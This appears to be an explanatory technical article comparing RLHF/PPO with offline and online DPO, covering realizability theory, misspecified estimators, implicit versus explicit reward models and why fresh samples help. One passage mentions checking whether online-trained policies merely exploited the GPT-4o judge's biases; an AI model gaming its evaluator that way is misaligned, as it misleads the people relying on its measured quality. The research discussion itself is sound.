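Recent training recipes use both families of methods. Liu and colleagues list PPO among the most widely used algorithms for the final stage, reinforcement learning. Lambert's examples of recent DPO use include Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.

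### How far the predicted tie fails

The equality theorem assumes that both methods use the same labels, β and fixed reference policy. No trial on a realistic task met all these conditions. The film-review experiment came close, and DPO outperformed PPO in it.

The prediction that PPO and DPO perform equally well is more accurate in practice than the headlines of these papers suggest. With the same labels, equal-sized models and reasonable tuning, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led DPO by less than one point and took roughly nine times as long to train. The gaps were large when DPO learned from preference pairs that were poorly suited to it, as in safety training, or when PPO could test new programs throughout training, as in coding tasks.

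The prediction fails more clearly when offline training is compared with online training. Tang and colleagues found a performance gap between the two even with the same loss and original labels. Lanchantin and colleagues largely closed a similar gap by training DPO on newer responses. Swamy and colleagues also found that online training did better with the same models and data. These results are puzzling in theory because a reward model trained on the same pairs adds no new human judgments.

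## When a model cannot represent the right answer

One possible reason PPO usually outperforms DPO is that real networks can't represent every policy or reward function. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when the realizability assumption fails. It keeps the other idealizations (Bradley–Terry labels, unlimited data and exact optimization) and evaluates each policy by the shared objective, calculated with the true reward.

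### Weak policies and weak reward models

Call a reward model strong if it can represent the true reward exactly, and a policy strong if it can represent the best possible policy. Otherwise the model is weak. The predictions are:

| Reward model | Policy | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Tie at the true optimum |
| Strong | Weak | RLHF is at least as good |
| Weak | Strong | DPO is at least as good |
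| Weak | Weak, able to express the same rewards | Tie below the optimum |
| Weak | Weak, able to express different rewards | Either can win |

An example based on their proofs shows why RLHF does better when the policy is weak. Suppose responses A and B each have a reward of 12 and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 1. The best possible policy splits almost all its probability between A and B, and it scores 11.59 on the objective.

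Now suppose the network can only represent policies in which C's probability is the geometric mean of A's and B's, $\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}$. If A and B are equally likely, C is just as likely, so the policy can make C unlikely only by making one of the good responses unlikely. Shi and colleagues also limit the ratio between the probabilities of A and B to about 55. The best remaining policy gives one good response 87%, the other 2% and C 12%, and scores 9.93. RLHF finds this policy because its reward model has learned the true rewards and its second stage maximizes the objective over the policies the network can represent.

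DPO stays at the reference policy, which scores 8.00. People choose A over B half the time, so DPO fits those labels best when A and B have equal implicit rewards. The comparisons with C don't change this. Making A more likely than C makes B less likely than C, and these effects cancel because people prefer A and B to C equally strongly. DPO's loss is lowest for the policy that predicts the labels most accurately, which here isn't the policy with the highest score.

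The gap depends on the size of the reward. If A and B had rewards below 3 (three times β), the uniform policy would be the best one available and DPO would lose nothing.

A weak reward model favours DPO. In this example, the policy can take any form, but the reward model must score C at the average of its scores for A and B. The best-fitting reward model then gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy and reaches 8.00, while DPO fits the labels exactly and reaches 11.59.

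When the reward model and the policy are both weak but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO fit the same function to the same labels. DPO's policy is already optimal for that function, so the two methods perform equally well. This result extends the equality theorem of Swamy and colleagues, which needed realizability once it included a reference policy. They matched the reward model to the policy's log-probabilities, whereas Shi and colleagues match it to the log-ratios between the policy and the reference policy. The policy network can then represent the best policy for any reward the reward model can learn.

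Shi and colleagues say that if the two weak models can express different rewards, the result depends on the quality of the learned rewards. Their examples don't fit this well if quality means fit to people's preferences. In one, RLHF's reward model can express only a single function, which wrongly puts A above B and fits the labels worse than DPO's implicit reward does. RLHF still wins, 0.73 to 0.67, because the mistake happens to move probability away from C. In another, RLHF's reward model fits better, but DPO's policy is better by only about 0.000005. These examples prove that either method can win, but they are little help in predicting the size of the gap.

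### Where online DPO helps

When both models are strong, offline DPO already reaches the optimum. The new comparisons that online DPO collects can't improve on that optimum, but they can change how training gets there. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampling scheme called PILAF, which draws some pairs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. With this scheme, the gradient of DPO's loss approximates the gradient of the shared objective. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow larger or the implicit reward fits them less well.

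Online DPO may not help when the reward model is strong and the policy is weak. In the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO with PILAF also ends at the uniform policy. Even if training starts from the best available policy, most of the gradient comes from comparisons of A with B, which people rate as equal. The total pull back towards uniform is more than six times as strong as the pull away from it.

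Online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when both models are weak and can express the same rewards. For example, with the same restricted policy but rewards of 24, 12 and 0, offline DPO and RLHF both give the best response, A, a probability of about 59% and score 15.6. Online DPO gives A a probability of 87% and scores 20.3.

The difference comes from comparisons of B with C. People nearly always prefer B, but the restricted policy can make B more likely than C only by making B more likely than A. In data from the reference policy, these comparisons are a third of all pairs of different responses, so fitting them limits A's probability. As online DPO makes A more common, comparisons of B with C become rarer, falling to under 2% at the final policy, so the policy no longer has to fit comparisons that hardly affect what it writes.

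Online DPO receives accurate labels for its new pairs, while RLHF's reward model learns only from the original pairs, so this isn't a pure comparison of algorithms. RLHF could also retrain its reward model on newly labeled pairs.

### DPO as a misspecified estimator

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* criticizes the example of a stuck DPO policy as degenerate and symmetric. It shows that DPO can also move in the wrong direction, even with unlimited labels and exact optimization. With $n_{ij}$ for the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, and $p^\star_{ij}$ for the true preference probability, DPO's implicit reward minimizes

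$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^\star_{ij}\,\|\,p^{r}_{ij}\big)$$

over the rewards $r$ that the policy can express, where $p^r_{ij}$ is the preference probability that $r$ implies. If the true reward is among them, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the set it searches. DPO then has to compromise between pairs, and it fits the most common ones best.

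The paper's toy problem comparing DPO with IPO also shows that DPO can make a policy worse, depending on how often each pair of responses is compared. Three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, the labels favour the first, so DPO raises θ. That also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best one but appears in few comparisons. At DPO's solution of θ = 0.40, the best response's probability has fallen from 33% to 21%, and the average reward from 1.00 to 0.90. With different pair counts, DPO moved θ to −0.43 and raised the best response's probability to 48%.

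RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward this way. The reference policy is always available and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the objective must have at least as high an average reward. Poor coverage doesn't explain the drop, since the reference policy gives all three responses the same probability.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty keeps the offsets in directions that, to a first approximation, don't affect the RLHF optimum. The offsets can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. The guarantee holds when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference.

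On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored:

| Method | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% |
| IPO | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% |

This is a large gain, but the comparison includes no RLHF run, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO moved the policy closer to RLHF's solution. The offsets also let training reduce the loss on a pair without moving the policy as far, which could help even if the policy gets no closer to that solution.

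*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that for a misspecification of size γ, DPO's shortfall is at least of order γ and RLHF's is at most of order γ², provided the reward model has enough capacity. At γ = 0.08, these bounds are 0.08 and about 0.006, ignoring constants. If the reward model lacks that capacity, RLHF's error could be as large as DPO's.

### Why a token-by-token policy has a harder target

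These results favour RLHF only if policies are too weak more often than reward models are. Shi and colleagues argue that this is likely, because a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy writes one token at a time. The policy's probability for each token must therefore reflect everything that could follow.

They express the policy's target through a quantity $q^\star$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $\exp(q^\star/\beta)$ and rescales. For the last token, $q^\star$ is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token it is

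$$q^\star(y_t)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^\star(s)/\beta\big)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the next token under the reference policy. This is a kind of average future reward that gives extra weight to good continuations, especially when β is small.

Suppose a response can start in two ways. After the first opening, the reference policy writes an ending worth 2 in 10% of cases and an ending worth 0 in the rest. After the second opening, the ending is always worth 1. The values of $q^\star$ depend on β and on the reference policy:

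| β | Chance of the good ending after the first opening | $q^\star$, first opening | $q^\star$, second opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.49 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.43 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.77 | 1 |

A simple reward can require a complicated policy. In all three cases, a reward model has to score the endings at 2, 0 and 1, but the policy's target for the first opening changes each time. The second opening starts out better, but raising the chance of the good ending or lowering β makes the first one better.

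The policy RLHF produces has the same limits. RLHF's advantage is that it can learn the reward first and then find the best policy within those limits. DPO learns the reward through the policy, so anything the policy can't represent also distorts the reward.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish which model is weaker in a real system. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 OpenAI project that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They first use it as an example of a reward model with much less capacity than the policy, which would favour DPO. Later, they take the success of small reward models as a sign that rewards are easier to represent than policies, which would favour RLHF.

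### How a simple reward can save data

With limited data, the harder target could put DPO at a disadvantage even if both models are strong. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which each response has two tokens. The first token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect its reward. They design the second token's features so that the expected future value depends on many features of the first token. The reward model's target for the first token is then sparse, with $k$ nonzero numbers, while the policy's target can have $d$.

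The theorem measures the mean squared error in reward differences over $n$ training pairs. Taking $d$ = 1,000 and $k$ = 50 and ignoring all constants gives:

| Method | Order of error | With these values | At 1 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, exact sparse search | $k\log d/n$ | 345/n | 0.0003 |
| Reward learning, ℓ1 penalty | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | $\sqrt{345/n}$ | 0.019 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 1,000/n | 0.001 |

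Exact sparse search therefore needs about a third as much data as DPO to reach the same error, although the missing constants could change that ratio considerably. The choice of $k$ is reasonable, since earlier work cited by Shi and colleagues found that an effective reward model can rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of its features.

Exact search is hard because it has to find which 50 of the 1,000 features matter. The ℓ1 penalty, which pushes unneeded parameters towards zero, is practical, but its guarantee is worse than DPO's once there are more than about 2,900 pairs. Its actual error may be lower than the guarantee. Developers usually train reward models by ordinary maximum likelihood, which does not use sparsity and in this setting has an error of order $d/n$, the same as DPO.

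The task is also very specific, since the second token repeats the first in every training response and both methods receive the correct parameters for the second token in advance. Shi and colleagues state that no estimator for the DPO model can do better than $d/n$, but this limit can't apply to every way of learning a policy, because RLHF with exact sparse search produces a policy of the same form with a smaller error. The limit applies to methods that treat the policy's target as an arbitrary set of $d$ numbers.

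A second theorem bounds the quality of the final policy, but more loosely. Its lower bound on DPO's shortfall applies when $n$ is at least of order $d^2\log d$, or about 6.9 million pairs here. At that size, DPO's shortfall is at least of order 0.14 and RLHF's is at most of order 0.22. These ranges overlap, so the theorem doesn't establish that RLHF produces the better policy with these values.

The theorem is best read as an example of how DPO can lose a simple structure that a reward model could use. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the theorem needs unusual models and an estimator tailored to the true reward. Shi and colleagues accept that the setting is specific but argue that the distortion is general.

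### Weakening GPT-2 on purpose

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model that they fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from a safety dataset. A separate model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. They compared RLHF with online DPO and created each kind of weakness by freezing layers:

| Model | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
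| Reward model | The true scoring model itself | Trained on safety labels, with only the last block and output layer adjustable |
| Policy | All layers adjustable | First half of the blocks frozen |

As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with a strong reward model and a weak policy, and online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a strong policy. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, but the theory allows either order there. When both were strong, RLHF's advantage grew as the team raised the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 to 4. This fits the theorem that online DPO approximates the shared objective less well when rewards are larger.

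The result for the weak reward model is hard to interpret. The model was trained on the dataset's safety labels, but the harmlessness model scored the policies. Some of the reward model's error may come from differences between those labels and scores, which more capacity wouldn't fix. The theory also assumes that online DPO gets labels that follow the true reward on every new pair. If the experiment used such labels, online DPO had access to the true reward through them, while RLHF had only the weak reward model.

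In another experiment, the team trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The reward models learned the preferences better, especially with fewer pairs. This supports the claim that learning a reward directly takes less data, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Other researchers have compared the two kinds of reward model on larger networks. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues looked for the cause. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and the same loss. The share of new preference pairs that each ranked correctly was:

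| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback chat | Paraphrased or translated chat pairs | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

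Explicit models were clearly more accurate on new chat pairs and on familiar tasks with different wording, but implicit models were more accurate when the training data was chat and the test was mathematics or code.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model calculates its score. An explicit model applies a linear layer to the network's representation of the whole response, so training on one response raises the scores of others with similar representations, even if they use different words. An implicit model adds up log-ratios for particular tokens. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words in that position, including synonyms.

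This effect can be strong. In one simple experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

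Razin and colleagues also prove that an implicit reward model can stay at 50% accuracy on unseen tokens while an explicit one generalizes. The proof assumes one-token responses and fixed internal representations, but the main experiments required neither. They found that an implicit model could recognize correct solutions to a graph problem without being able to generate any, so the difficulty of generating good answers doesn't explain its lower accuracy as a reward model.

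A gap between RLHF and DPO could come from the way networks generalize, even when both can represent the right answer. In the agreement test, both models could represent a reward that fitted the training data perfectly, but training led them to different rewards for other responses.

Better ranking accuracy also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Tang and colleagues' online policies ranked the training pairs less accurately than their offline policies but generated better responses.

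### Do the earlier trials fit?

Shi and colleagues list several earlier studies as support for their theory. Other findings from the same studies make the match less convincing:

| Study | Explanation from the theory | Other finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews | DPO won because PPO's reward model was weak | DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward |
| Xu and colleagues, safety and code | PPO won because it had an accurate reward and the policy was weak | On introductory coding problems, PPO's lead was 8.5 points at 7B, 3.4 at 13B and 10.2 at 34B |
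| Ivison and colleagues, general tasks | PPO won because its reward model was good | A 13B reward model with much higher benchmark accuracy led to a slightly worse policy |
| Razin and colleagues, reward accuracy | DPO learns rewards less well | The implicit models did better at judging mathematics and code after chat training |

The film-review result is the clearest mismatch, and poor optimization explains it better than a weak reward model does. A weak policy should matter less as models grow, but PPO's lead in the coding trial didn't shrink steadily. Tang and colleagues did find that larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training, but only slowly.

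Shi and colleagues also cite results from Swamy and colleagues as evidence that online DPO can't help much when the policy is weak. But in Lanchantin and colleagues' trial, online DPO far outperformed offline DPO and roughly matched GRPO. The theory could accommodate this result too, by assuming that the policy was strong enough or that both models were weak.

None of these studies measured whether its policy or reward model could represent the right answer. Without that measurement, we could attribute any PPO win to a weak policy and any DPO win to a weak reward model. The lower accuracy of implicit rewards wasn't a new prediction, since researchers had already reported it in 2024. The GPT-2 experiment is better evidence than these explanations because Shi and colleagues chose which model to weaken before comparing the methods. A stronger test would do the same with a larger model, give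 both methods the same labels, vary only which model is weakened, and check whether the winner changes.

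## Why fresh samples help although they add no human information

Online training usually produces better responses than offline DPO, even when the reward model that labels the fresh samples was trained on the same preference pairs. Swamy and colleagues tested six explanations and favoured the hypothesis that judging a response is easier to learn than writing one.

### What the data processing inequality rules out

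The puzzle comes from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be people's preferences, $X$ the labelled pairs, and $Y$ anything a computer derives from $X$ without consulting people again. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. The theorem is

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W).$$

The reward model, its scores for new responses and the final policy are all examples of $Y$. Swamy and colleagues trained on about 92,900 pairs. A label that picks one of two responses carries at most one bit, so their labels hold at most 12 kilobytes of information about the raters. Scoring more summaries with the reward model wouldn't raise that limit.

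However, the inequality limits how much information the data contain and doesn't determine how much of it a particular learner can extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces such puzzles to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. It gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. An observer with unlimited computation could deduce every good move from the rules, so AlphaZero's practice games would add no information. An observer with limited computation couldn't do this, so the trained program would be useful to it even if it already had the rules.

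*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which contain the enemy's plans but must be decrypted before anyone can use them. It describes computation as creating usable information and so invalidating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) replies that processing only makes existing information easier to use, so the inequality stands. The disagreement is mainly about words, since the inequality always holds for mutual information but can fail for usable information.

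Online training can therefore outperform offline DPO without violating information theory, as long as offline DPO fails to extract everything useful from the pairs. Under the ideal conditions of the equality theorem, DPO matches RLHF. An explanation of the gap in practice must identify where real offline training falls short and why using a reward model recovers some of the loss.

### One optimizer, two sources of data

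For TL;DR summarization, Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human-written summaries. From each resulting checkpoint, they trained both a DPO policy and a reward model on the same preference pairs.

Most earlier trials compared DPO with PPO, which changes the algorithm along with the data. Swamy and colleagues used DPO's loss for everything. For an online run, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new preference pair. The main runs were:

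| Run | Starting policy | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fine-tuned model | Human-labelled, one pass |
| Offline DPO, doubled | Fine-tuned model | Human-labelled, two passes |
| Online DPO, first round | Fine-tuned model | Its own samples, ranked by the reward model |
| Online DPO, second round | Offline DPO policy | Its own samples, ranked by the reward model |

GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 prompts, and the team repeated the training with three seeds. First-round online DPO had a win rate roughly 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO. The gap stayed about the same when the team trained on smaller fractions of the preference data. With 600 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

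Extra training doesn't explain the gap either, because the first-round run took as many gradient steps as offline DPO. The second-round run also beat offline DPO trained for two passes. To check that the online policies weren't just exploiting GPT-4o's biases, the team scored them on a combined measure of fit to the preference data and distance from the reference policy. The second round improved that score too.

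These runs were only partly online. The team sampled responses to all prompts once before each round, so the policy never trained on samples from its updated versions within a round. The second round also penalized distance from the offline DPO policy instead of the original reference policy, which let the policy move further from the original overall.

The paper describes the training data as the only difference between offline and online DPO, but its appendix lists another. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's choices much less random, and adjusted the online loss to match by multiplying the model's token scores by ten. The same change in two tokens' scores therefore changes their log-ratio ten times as much, so β was on a different scale in each run, although both used β = 0.05. Earlier comparisons of loss functions showed how much a mismatch in β can matter,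 though the team says it spent a long time tuning offline DPO.

### Five explanations that Swamy and colleagues doubted

One explanation is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Tang and colleagues settled on it after rejecting others. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels for fresh samples are only the reward model's predictions, so the samples contain no new human preferences, and that someone with the reward model could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling at all. Both points are true of a learner with unlimited computation, but they don't show that fresh samples are useless to a network trained for one pass. The explanation is therefore less thoroughly refuted than it seems.

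**Offline training keeps the policy too loosely tied to the reference.** This is the coverage argument of Song and colleagues. Swamy and colleagues accept that it contributes but give four reasons why it isn't enough:

- Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap.
- SimPO does well without any reference policy.
- Online methods also win on tasks where staying near the reference has little value.
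- Their own offline and online runs used the same form of penalty.

The last reason is weaker than it seems. With fresh samples, DPO's penalty applies to responses the policy generates, so the online run may have been better regularized.

**One hypothesis is that online training is an easier optimization problem.** The team used the same optimizer for both methods, which rules out simple versions of this idea. In a subtler version, redundant data can still save computation, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, the team added the prompts from the fine-tuning data to an online run, which more than doubled its training set but barely changed the win rate. The subtler version could still be right, because the first 92,900 prompts may already have supplied most of the benefit.

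**Varied data can't fully explain why fresh samples help.** The human-labelled pairs came from many different policies, and a reward model might make better use of that variety than a policy does. To test this, the team built a narrow dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. The second online round still improved on offline DPO.

The first round, however, only matched offline DPO in this experiment. Swamy and colleagues call that unsurprising, because the round amounts to relabelling the same model's samples with a learned reward model instead of GPT-4o. But if learning a simple reward first is what helps, as their theory holds, it should help here too. An explanation based on fresh samples fits the result better. Offline DPO was already training on its starting policy's own samples, so the first online round had little to add, while the second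 used samples from an improved policy. The reward model's labelling errors may also have cancelled out an advantage in the first round.

**Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses.** Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a response: an ordinary reward model, the policy's log-probability, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out preference pairs, the ordinary reward model fit best and DPO's implicit reward worst. They then used each one to choose the best of several new summaries, and as the number of samples grew, the quality of the chosen summaries followed the same order. So the reward model did generalize better, but it was already better on familiar data. They conclude that this leaves unexplained why it was better there, since the models had started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same pairs.

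### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Their preferred explanation starts from the fact that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour. Computer scientists call this difference a generation–verification gap. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, some problems have this gap no matter how clever the solver is.

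The gap could affect how a model learns to solve a maze, for example. A reward model only needs to learn that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs to know which way to turn in every cell it might enter. Comparisons of whole routes can teach the reward model its rule long before they teach the policy every correct turn.

The explanation assumes that the reward is simpler than the best policy for it and that the network needs fewer examples to learn simpler functions. If both hold, RLHF's first stage finds a simple reward that fits the labels, and its second stage finds a good policy for that reward. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels equally well but correspond to no simple reward.

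Fresh samples can help even when the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same functions. The result depends on which of those functions training reaches first, and there is evidence that neural networks favour simple ones. A reward can also be converted mathematically into its best policy and back, but going from reward to policy is harder because it means solving a reinforcement learning problem.

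Swamy and colleagues support the first assumption by varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much capacity, but the experiment didn't measure how much capacity writing them takes. Shi and colleagues' sparse-reward theorem shows that the second assumption holds in a specially constructed task.

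Some later evidence comes from *The Future of Facts* (2026), which fine-tuned models from four families on invented facts and tracked when they could recognize a correct answer and when they could produce one. The models consistently learned to recognize answers before they could produce them, and they retained recognition better after further training on other material. However, after researchers changed a fact, models sometimes accepted both the old and the new answer.

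### Two tasks designed to remove the gap

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on any task where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks.

In the first experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. A one-token response would require no planning, because the policy's best probabilities follow directly from the rewards of the possible tokens. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results. A second round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about 1 point. With 6,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a 1-point difference could easily be noise.

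The second task used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words appear in the same order in a reference summary. If the reference is "my cat broke the vase" and the model writes "the cat broke a vase", three of the five words match in order, for a score of 0.6. To score summaries this way, a reward model would have to learn the reference summary for every post. A policy that had learned the references could copy them, so generating a summary would be no harder than scoring one. On this task, online DPO gave no improvement over offline DPO. A second pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

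Few theories in this field have passed a test like this. Swamy and colleagues built their explanation around a gap they already knew about, but it then predicted that the gap would disappear in two particular cases. The gap had appeared in every earlier experiment in the paper except the first round on the narrow dataset, so either prediction could have failed.

But other explanations predict the same two results. Two-word summaries leave little room for differences of any kind. A fixed dataset also covers far more of the possible responses when they are this short, so the coverage theory of Song and colleagues predicts a smaller gap too. And small errors in token probabilities accumulate less over short responses.

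In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been inaccurate because it had no access to the references for new posts. Optimizing against an inaccurate reward model shouldn't help under any theory. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a complicated reward that the reward model still learns accurately.

Both tasks also remove a possible advantage of length. If online training made ordinary summaries longer and GPT-4o's judgments favored longer summaries, that advantage would disappear with two-word summaries and with the version of ROUGE-L used here, which penalizes unmatched words.

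The steady gap across dataset sizes is harder to count as support. If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would teach the policy everything directly. Swamy and colleagues found no sign of the gap shrinking and suggest that summarization needs far more data than they had. That may be true, but their explanation would have fit a shrinking gap just as well.

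The evidence also comes from one main task, one family of fairly small models and one judge. GPT-4o both wrote the training data for the two-word experiment and graded the results, so that experiment contains no human preferences.

### Does a policy have to generate in order to judge?

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can judge perfectly while generating almost nothing correct. This result challenges one part of the account above, in which Swamy and colleagues say DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because DPO has to learn a generator, which is more complex than a judge.

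An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, not on how large that probability is. To rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, the total probability of correct responses needs to rise by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that is about 148. If the reference policy produces a correct response once in a billion samples, the trained policy's implicit reward could rank all responses correctly while the policy still produces a correct one only about once in seven million samples.

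They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After Pythia-1B was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but Pythia-1B didn't generate a single correct route.

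Razin and colleagues attribute the usual accuracy gap to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words, as seen in their experiments with paraphrased responses. They also ruled out two simpler causes, since the gap remained when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward and when they made the explicit model score every intermediate token.

They say the difficulty of generation may still explain why DPO's *policies* are worse than RLHF's, even if it doesn't explain why DPO's implicit rewards are less accurate. But their word-level account also offers a competing explanation for the policies. A reward model that recognizes good summaries in unfamiliar wording can usefully label fresh samples, even if its reward is no simpler than the policy.

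The route-finding example also suggests a limit to online training. If the policy never produces a correct route, even a perfect reward model has no correct route to reward.

### Rival explanations for the value of fresh samples

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, argue that each round of training makes the next round's data more useful. A slightly better policy writes more responses close to the best ones, so comparing them reveals more about what the best policy looks like. If $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target, then reaching an error of ε takes on the order of

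$$C\ln(1/\varepsilon)\ \text{ comparisons online},\qquad C/\varepsilon^2\ \text{ offline}.$$

For an error of 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is about 4.6$C$ against 10,000$C$.

This is a good reason to keep collecting labels as a model improves, but it doesn't resolve the paradox. In the theory, every new pair gets a label that follows people's true preferences, so each round adds new human information. The offline limit applies to any method that learns only from comparisons of the starting policy's responses, including RLHF with a reward model trained on those comparisons, however many samples it draws later. Because the limit applies to both RLHF and DPO, the theorem can't explain why one beats the other.

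In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) dispute that fresh samples are needed. On instruction following, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times as high after online training as after offline training. They then changed the offline method to regularly replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, and to clip each token's log-ratio, with different limits for increases and decreases. With these changes, training on the same offline data matched online training. On mathematics, the modified version of GRPO could draw new samples up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

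According to prospect theory, which also inspired KTO, people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh use this to argue that fresh samples and clipping both bring training closer to how people perceive a model's range of responses. Their argument depends on people misjudging the probabilities of text in the same way as those of bets. A simpler explanation is that clipping and a moving reference keep each update small and reliable. The moving reference also changes the objective, as it did in Xu and colleagues' PPO runs.

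Whatever the mechanism, the modified DPO found equally good policies without fresh samples, which is a problem for the view that offline methods must search a harder space. The result holds only if the offline responses are already fairly likely under the starting model. The method's inventors describe their explanation as complementary to that of Swamy and colleagues.

The advantage of fresh samples extends beyond text but depends on the labels. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with online and offline DPO. Online DPO had the higher win rate over the original model on all five measures, by 3 to 19 points. When training used only preferred images, however, the offline version did much better, because the images in the fixed dataset were better than those the model generated during training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence,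 Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) studied a small annotator model labelling a larger model's responses, and warns that online training can give disappointing results in this setup unless developers keep updating the annotator as the policy changes.

### Does the gap grow on longer tasks?

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that if planning is what makes writing harder than judging, online training should have an even larger advantage on tasks that need longer plans, such as extended conversations or multi-step tool use by AI agents.

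The forecast is difficult to test with agents, because an agent gets information from its environment that was not in the original dataset, such as the pages a search engine returns or whether a program passes its tests. That information alone could give online training a wide lead. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) attributes PPO's large lead over iterative DPO on competition programming to the importance of intermediate steps, which would fit the forecast. But PPO in that trial, by Xu and colleagues, could run tests on each new program, which could also explain the lead.

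Recent results on long tasks are mixed. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) trained models on planning problems of different lengths. With one mixture of good and bad example moves, GRPO improved short plans but did little for long ones. The study attributes this to the reward, which arrives only at the end and so gives the same credit to good and bad moves within a long attempt. But reinforcement learning produced large improvements on some long tasks that the model almost never solved beforehand.

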